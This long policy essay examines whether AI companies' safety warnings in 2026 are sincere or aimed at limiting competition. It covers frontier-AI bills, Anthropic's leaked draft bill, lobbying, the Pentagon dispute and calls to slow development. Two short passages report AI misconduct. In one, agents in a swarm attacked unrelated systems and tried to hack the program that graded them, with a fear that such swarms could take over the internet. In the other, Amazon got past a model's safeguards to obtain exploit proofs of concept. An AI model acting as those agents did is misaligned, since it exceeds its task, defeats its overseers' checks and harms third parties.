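A startup that earns $50 million a year and spends $100 million on research could afford to cross the computing threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip in practice performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. But the startup is far below both financial thresholds, so the framework would not impose any obligations on it, whether or not it published its weights.

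Meta would be covered. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising and might not count as AI revenue, but its research spending is far above $1 billion.

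Moonshot is close to the threshold. Its earlier model, Kimi K2, used 32 billion of its trillion parameters on each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters. If Moonshot increased the parameters used on each token in proportion and trained on the same amount of text, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Twice as much text would put it well over. Even then, the framework would cover Moonshot only if its revenue or research budget was large enough, and an American agency would struggle to enforce the duties against a company in Beijing.

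So the framework might not have covered the model putting the most pressure on Anthropic's prices that summer, which suggests that Anthropic did not design the thresholds to catch open-weight rivals. The thresholds also fit poorly with Anthropic's safety argument. In July Amodei asked for tests of every sufficiently capable model, but a rule based on computing and money can miss a capable model that was cheap to train. The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less computing, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may then make sense.

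The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill of the summer, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same number, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares an earlier draft of the bill with state laws. On the estimates above, neither Llama 3.1 nor K3 would reach that threshold.

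Above that line, the FRONTIER Act's duties increase with size. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, measured over 36 months:

- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit.
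- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed evaluator.

This design limits the advantage that large firms can gain from fixed compliance costs, because only the largest pay for the most expensive duty.

### Duties an open-weight developer cannot meet

Most of the duties in Anthropic's framework apply before or at release. An open-weight developer can test a model, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator as easily as a closed one can. An open-weight developer can also meet the framework's requirement to report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it will discover fewer because it can't monitor its users.

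Duties that assume a developer still controls its model are hard to apply once the weights are public. In extreme cases the framework would let an agency order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Meta could take down its download page and stop serving the model in its apps, but it could not restrict the copies people had already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, goes further. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes the bill's purpose, which is to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Read literally, that would prohibit releasing such a system's weights. Lawmakers could avoid this result with the limit that Wiener put into SB 1047, but then the switch would not work on the copies that criminals were most likely to use.

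Anthropic's framework would also require developers to protect their model weights from theft and to watch for distillation, but it doesn't explain how these security duties apply to weights the developer has chosen to publish. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring protection only for "nonpublic model weights".

Under that text, publishing a model's weights can also require its own risk assessment. The definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification, so publishing weights counts. The text also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that sold access to a closed model for a year and then published its weights might therefore have to report on the risks twice. This seems a sensible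 way to handle an irreversible decision, and the company could still publish.

A broader 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also explicitly covers open release. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy an advanced system, including an open-source one, unless its developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. A developer that broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day.

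Under both CounselStack's text of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer isn't to blame if its model repeats information that is already available to the public in much the same form, such as in a textbook. But the information has to be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so an open-weight developer can't defend itself by showing that ten other open models would give the same answer. Both texts therefore compare each model with a world that has no foundation models, rather than measuring the marginal risk it adds to existing ones. Lawmakers may have had a good reason for this, since otherwise each dangerous release would excuse the next one.

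Even a neutral rule can be harder on open models. Anthropic's framework lets an agency act when an evaluation finds that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe, taking active safeguards into account. Two models with identical abilities could get different results, because only the developer of a closed model can point to filters and account bans. Anyone who accepts the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that open-weight safeguards have fundamental limits will think this difference is justified, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

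### The draft that leaked

The confidential bill was Anthropic's attempt to turn the framework into law. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, citing three people who knew of the lobbying. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. The bill was weaker on several points than both the framework and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

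| | Anthropic's framework, June | Leaked draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Standards, with licensing and pooled funding as options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them | Need a Commerce Department licence and proof of independence |
| Who can block a model | An agency directly, or a court at its request | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary, with later review |
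| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate evaluations | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk on the same scale |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; states also barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overridden on transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
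| Later changes | Yearly review, with a possible role for agency rules | No power for Commerce to set standards for evaluators or safe models | Commerce writes and updates detailed rules |

The harm thresholds, which attracted press attention, came from California law and matched the FRONTIER Act's. The draft added that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

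The evaluators caused more concern. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had itself warned of this problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggesting that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

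Anthropic's draft gave courts a larger role than the FRONTIER Act did. The FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The developer could then demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order. Anthropic's draft required the department to persuade a federal judge before a model could be suspended. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

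Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. It also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law.

Hashim's broadest objection was that the draft would be hard to improve. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards, and it overrode the state laws that might have filled the gap, so any stronger rule would have needed a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation concerned with AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology.

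A month earlier, on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Encode, the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups had sent the Senate a letter asking for what they considered the minimum: binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic's draft made audits compulsory, but the auditors' independence was doubtful, and the draft fell short on the other two points.

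Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on companies' security, and it addressed containment failures and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research.

### Anthropic's defence and Amodei's admission

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied over the following weekend, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared its draft with a few offices. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing AI development were too new to put into legal language.

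Cimino conceded most on preemption. He promised new wording that would leave states an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". Safety advocates had reason to welcome this, but it could matter a great deal to open-weight developers, because a state could then pass its own version of the Kill Switch Act, possibly without an exception for copies outside the developer's control.

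He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, although the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government could never use it. He compared the procedure to emergency action over workplace hazards or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds directly from California law, and that they neither freed companies from liability nor limited the government's other powers, but that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

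Amodei gave a different account on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document with preemption wording that was too broad. He said that the company's position had not changed and that he would personally take part in lobbying in the coming months.

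Amodei's account is hard to reconcile fully with the spokesperson's statement in October that the bill represented the framework. If his account is right, Anthropic's lobbyists were showing Congress a bill on the company's most important subject that its chief executive had not read. He would then not have knowingly asked for something different from what he said in public. But his sincerity would also be a poor guide to what Anthropic requests, because other people write the requests.

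### What the draft suggests about motive

Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc describes any clause aimed at open-weight models in Anthropic's confidential draft bill. Anthropic could have used the bill's confidentiality to hide rules that would hurt open-weight rivals, such as government approval before any release, a duty to recall dangerous models, or expensive licensed evaluators. The draft had no licensing for evaluators, and it made blocking any model difficult. A judge weighing an order against an open model would have had to consider the harm to every business that relied on it.

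The draft is better evidence against the competition reading than Amodei's public rejection of a ban in July, because Anthropic didn't expect the public to see the draft. But it shows only what the company wrote for a few offices. It doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists said in meetings, or settle whether the July reports of lobbying against Chinese models were accurate. Anthropic could also have wanted protection from open models through trade policy while drafting a neutral safety law.

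The deregulation reading predicted the draft much better. On that reading, a company would praise strong rules, then work privately for weaker ones and for preemption. The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, made models hard to block and overridden some state laws. But the reading does not fully explain the draft, because Anthropic's bill would also have introduced independent evaluations and incident reports, which no federal law required from AI developers. A company that wanted only to escape regulation could have asked Congress to override state laws without replacing them.

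Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect another motive, fear of the government. After two of its models were taken off the market in June, Anthropic had reason to want a judge between itself and officials who might act out of spite. The FRONTIER Act also offers some similar protection, since federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. Fear explains why the draft relied on courts and barred other agencies from suspending models, but not why it let evaluators certify themselves.

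Anthropic may also have been trying to write legislation that could pass. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to vote for any AI law that did not constrain state or federal regulation. This is a good explanation for the preemption but a less convincing one for the weaker evaluators, because the FRONTIER Act required licences and already had sponsors from both parties.

The drafters may also have been careless, which is in effect what Amodei claims. But careless drafting should produce some mistakes that hurt the developer as well as some that help it, and the main weaknesses in this bill all favoured the developer. The better security provisions are the strongest evidence that the drafters weren't only serving the company's interests.

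Anthropic had been open about some of the differences between the draft and its public position. The framework had listed enforcement through courts as one option, and said that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model". The change on preemption is harder to excuse. The draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June, that Congress should override state laws only if the federal system was at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

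OpenAI's federal proposals were also milder than the licensing system Altman had suggested in 2023. The blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 would make testing compulsory but would not let the evaluator block a release, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to choose "meaningful action over policy perfection", Semafor reported. OpenAI's move away from licensing is hard to explain if it wanted rules that only a few large companies could satisfy, unless it had concluded that its own models would be the first to fail.

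### The bills of late 2026

Congress was by then moving towards stronger rules than either company had drafted. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

On 19 November, three House members from both parties announced an outline for a new AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed in early December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations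 of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, as the FRONTIER Act's July text would have.

A regulator's power to block an open-weight model matters mostly before release, because a later order can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A regulator that knows it has only one chance may examine an open model more strictly than a closed one, even if the law treats them alike.

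The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Of the three bills, it is the closest to the licensing that Ng denounced in 2023. Open-weight developers could apply too, but they would have to convince the regulator that a model would stay safe after other people removed its safeguards. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead let developers publish weights after reporting on the risks, unless the commerce secretary found an imminent danger.

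The companies' positions on these bills could distinguish between competing interpretations of their safety warnings more clearly than the leaked draft did. A developer of closed models that wanted to stop competition from open models should prefer the MONITOR Act and resist exemptions for models too weak to be dangerous. One that wanted less regulation should oppose all three bills, or offer to support one in exchange for preemption. A developer that meant its warnings about catastrophic risk should accept a strong regulator even if its own next model would be the first to be regulated.

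### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying spending shows how much companies care about policy, but seldom which policies they want. According to federal disclosures, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million. Anthropic, the company most often accused of frightening Washington into regulation, had passed its 2025 total by the middle of 2026 but was still a much smaller spender than Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights.

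Campaign money is easier to interpret because political groups usually say what they support. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political committees to support state candidates who favoured the AI industry.

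In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. The gift cost the company money and made it powerful enemies, which fits the view that it believes its warnings. But $20 million is small for a company of Anthropic's size, and a firm hoping to shape the coming rules might consider it well spent. OpenAI's position is less clear, since its president was funding opponents of state AI laws while the company claimed credit for helping to pass them.

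The largest of these known campaign commitments came from people and companies that wanted less regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz and Meta both had an interest in open models. Critics who treat political spending as a sign of attempted regulatory capture should be equally suspicious of them.

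## The defensive argument for racing and military contracts

AI companies ask governments for help as well as for rules. They want limits on China's supply of chips, faster approval for data centres and power plants, and more government customers. They justify these requests by arguing that careful or democratic developers must stay ahead or worse actors will lead, which is known as the defensive argument for racing. Critics suspect this argument is a sales pitch, since several companies that make it also sell AI to the military.

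### From military advantage to government help

The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that has it a large military advantage.
2. Authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build it whether or not democracies do.
3. Developers in democracies therefore have to stay ahead.
4. Their governments should help them do so.

Amodei has given the fullest version of this argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of advanced chips, keep such chips from adversaries, and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

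In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, Amodei explained how such a lead might last. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, it might pull ahead militarily, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought that temporary lead might become durable.

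Altman made a similar case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He presented the future of AI as a choice between an authoritarian version and a democratic one led by the United States and its allies. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

In another version of the argument, about companies rather than countries, a careful developer has to lead so that others will copy its safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's racing makes its competitors race too.

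The third step is the weakest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to produce drones. He also worries that a large American lead might convince Beijing that it was losing its chance to take Taiwan, and that it should move while it still could. And he finds it odd that Amodei warns that humans could lose control of AI yet assumes, when he writes about China, that whichever government owns it will control it. Amodei answers that Chinese developers would take the risks that American ones are trying to prevent. That answer depends on American developers being more careful, which a race makes harder.

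### What the companies want from the state

Even if democracies have to lead, it doesn't follow that they should subsidise, deregulate or buy from any particular company. The companies' requests are therefore better evidence of their interests than the argument is.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for defence, but not in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic opponents. Later that year, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China has nearly caught up.

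| Text | What it asks of government | Likely benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's article, 2024 | Infrastructure, security measures, rules on exports and investment, international norms | Cheaper and faster construction |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | A secure chip supply, closed to adversaries | Weaker Chinese rivals |
| Amodei on DeepSeek, 2025 | Tighter and better enforced chip controls | Weaker Chinese rivals |
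| OpenAI's submission, 2025 | Relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, infrastructure, government adoption of AI | Fewer rules, less legal risk, cheaper construction, new customers |
| Amodei on AI's adolescence, 2026 | No advanced chips for China; AI for democratic defence agencies; laws to protect civil liberties | Weaker Chinese rivals and defence customers, but limits on what it can sell them |
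| Anthropic on 2028, 2026 | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, faster adoption in democracies | Weaker Chinese rivals, more customers |

OpenAI's list is the hardest to explain by national security alone. A right to train on copyrighted books might help American companies keep up with Chinese ones that ignore copyright, but OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over that practice. Amodei's early requests were narrower, and chip controls don't directly bring a company revenue. But by 2026, Anthropic was also asking governments to speed up adoption of products like its own.

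Defenders of open models also use the first three steps of the argument but draw a different conclusion. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama, whose licence otherwise prohibited military use, to American defence agencies and contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model. Meta responded that the world was going to build on some country's open models, and that those models should be American. The letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026 likewise had "American AI Leadership" in its title. Amodei wants to keep a scarce resource from China, whereas Meta and Nvidia want American technology to spread so widely that Chinese technology does not, and each policy suits the business of the company recommending it.

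The argument is also older than the current AI industry. Abiri cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for his 2018 Senate testimony, when critics wanted to break up Facebook. In them, Zuckerberg described American technology companies as a key national asset and warned that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese companies.

### Does talk of a race loosen rules?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks that this is what the talk is for. The "Regulation Sacrifice" he describes is the belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. He says it rests on three assumptions:

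- A lead gained by moving fast will last.
- Rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
- Getting there first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed release takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index against the first assumption. On a popular leaderboard based on users' votes, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by only 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times China's computing capacity, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that if such an advantage in resources could not preserve a lead for 13 months, governments would be accepting permanent risks in return for a temporary benefit.

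The figures look different when converted into time. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older. In July 2026, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. These are rough estimates of different things, but they suggest that the gap shrank slowly. Scores can also converge because a test has become too easy for every leading model. On one widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The figures also don't test Amodei's main claim, which is about what happens once AI does much of the work of building AI.

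Abiri's point about trading safety for a few months still holds, since even six months is a small gain for giving up oversight. OpenAI did use the race to ask for less oversight. In its submission, it said that a patchwork of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google, also citing national security, asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

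Anthropic fits the theory less well. Abiri quotes its request for an effort to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but Anthropic was writing about barriers to federal agencies' own use of AI, which it wanted removed to make sales easier, not to weaken safety rules. In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to build the ability to test any powerful model quickly. Abiri also quotes Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he argued against a pause because it would hand power to adversaries. In the same testimony, Amodei asked for compulsory testing and auditing.

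Abiri also doesn't establish how much talk of a race with China affects policy. The clearest test was the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. His study shows that the race is a common argument for deregulation, which politicians use at least as much as companies do, but it doesn't reliably show what a particular company wants.

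### The Pentagon's contracts

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military applications. Altman published his article on democratic AI that July, and in December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI sent its submission to the White House in March. In June, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded agreements with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI.

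The speeches may not have led to the contracts, even though listing them together makes it look that way. The Pentagon would have had reason to approach these four companies whatever they said about China, because it had been buying AI for years and by 2025 they made most of the best American models. It also offered all four the same contract ceiling, although some had made the defensive argument much more forcefully than others. Seeking defence work could also have prompted the speeches, since a company that has decided to enter the defence market will start to talk like a defence contractor.

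A sincere company would also seek military contracts, because someone who believes that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves ought to want their armies to have it. To show that this argument won contracts, a critic would need evidence from procurement records or officials' testimony that it affected a decision. A case in which an equally good supplier lost a contract because it had kept quiet about China would also help.

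The amounts were also modest. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the full $200 million would have been less than 1.5% of that. Chip controls and preemption could be worth far more to a frontier developer than these agreements.

### The uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its terms barred using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

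Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for either excluded use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. Agencies can already buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he said current models were not reliable enough.

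Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel its cooperation. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which would prevent military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

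Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was likely punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while a second case continued.

Anthropic's competitors accepted broader terms. xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI said the agreement respected the same two limits, but the agreement relied mainly on existing law and on technical safeguards that OpenAI would run itself. Altman soon admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance. Google reportedly signed in April, with language that discouraged the disputed uses but gave the company no veto. In May the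 Pentagon announced classified agreements with a larger group, which included Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the open-weight model startup Reflection AI, but not Anthropic.

This is the best evidence against the idea that Anthropic makes the defensive argument mainly to win military contracts. A company with that aim could have just signed, as Anthropic's competitors did. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, and it stood to lose much more than $200 million because many of its business customers also work for the Pentagon.

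The refusal had benefits too. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and the refusal probably helped Anthropic recruit and keep staff. But the company could hardly have counted on a surge in downloads to make up for being blacklisted. Its position was also consistent with an essay Amodei had published a month earlier, in which he called for "guardrails for everyone, even as we empower 'good' actors" against bad ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hegseth's directive was already a few weeks old by then, so the essay may have been partly a negotiating position.

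The dispute provides little evidence about whether AI companies' safety warnings are meant to limit competition, because a company can refuse to help with surveillance on principle and still hope that safety rules will hold back its rivals.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, they were off the market for twenty days, and the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too. The timing was bad for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company had filed draft papers for a stock-market listing in early June and had just released Fable 5.

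Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that the order was triggered by fears that China might gain access to Mythos and by a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let it write "proofs of concept", small programs that show a security flaw is real. Security teams use these to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can use them too. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed for defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

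The episode is some evidence against the view that safety warnings are marketing. Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Mythos Preview may have impressed customers, but it also gave officials a reason to treat the next model as a threat. If total revenue was near the $65 billion a year reported in August, twenty days of sales came to about $3.6 billion. Anthropic lost only part of that, since customers could still use its older models, but the loss would probably still have exceeded the value of the entire Pentagon agreement.

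But the order does not show that the earlier warnings were sincere. Anthropic did not choose this loss, and a cynical strategy can backfire as easily as an honest one. Its conduct afterwards is better evidence, because by July it knew that it could lose its best products if it frightened the government. A company that warned only for advantage would then have had good reason to tone down its warnings.

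### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's warnings instead became more alarming. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

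His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside specialists would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Democratic coordination:** Frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stood in the way.
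- **Global coordination:** Democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

The plan keeps the defensive argument. Bauschard reports that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies were six months ahead, they could use up to six months for extra safety work. Earlier essays had treated this lead as a source of military power, but here it provides time for safety work. That also makes chip controls a safety measure, because they increase the time available. Abiri's evidence of a shrinking gap counts against the argument here, since such a gap would leave very little time for that work.

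In November Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He still rejected a pause. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states to build on, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions were stricter than the draft bill his lobbyists had shown to Congress.

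A company that used fear of China to sell AI would be unlikely to ask its customers' governments to slow AI down. The essays are therefore evidence against the view that the company invokes China simply to sell its product. They are much weaker evidence against the view that it wants to hold back competitors, because the company in front may gain from a rule that slows everyone. Some opponents objected instead that the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had responded to the plan with a series of posts about winning the race.

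### A cartel for safety?

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call within a day, according to Parekh. When competitors agree to hold back their products, they are usually trying to keep prices up. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

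The legal problem is real, however, because American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the courts have been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers said that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court answered that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to delay better models would invite the same answer. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, ten months before Amodei's essay, that fear of antitrust action could deter even beneficial cooperation. Felstead (2026) raised the problem again in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

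The critics reply, with good reason, that companies don't need an exemption if Congress sets the limits itself. A law limiting how fast each developer may go requires no agreement among developers, and it leaves the decision with people who don't profit from it. Amodei's November proposals moved in this direction.

Whether pacing would help the leaders also depends on who has to slow down. If the limits applied only to the most capable models, open-weight developers a few months behind could use the time to catch up, and closed developers would lose the advantage that lets them charge more. If the limits applied to everyone, the leaders would keep their positions and save money on research. The plan is therefore most suspicious if it would slow the followers too. But in Amodei's view, followers who reached the same capabilities would create the same dangers, so a sincere plan would have to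 include them eventually.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because banks admit supervisors only when the government makes them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators, and says that if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

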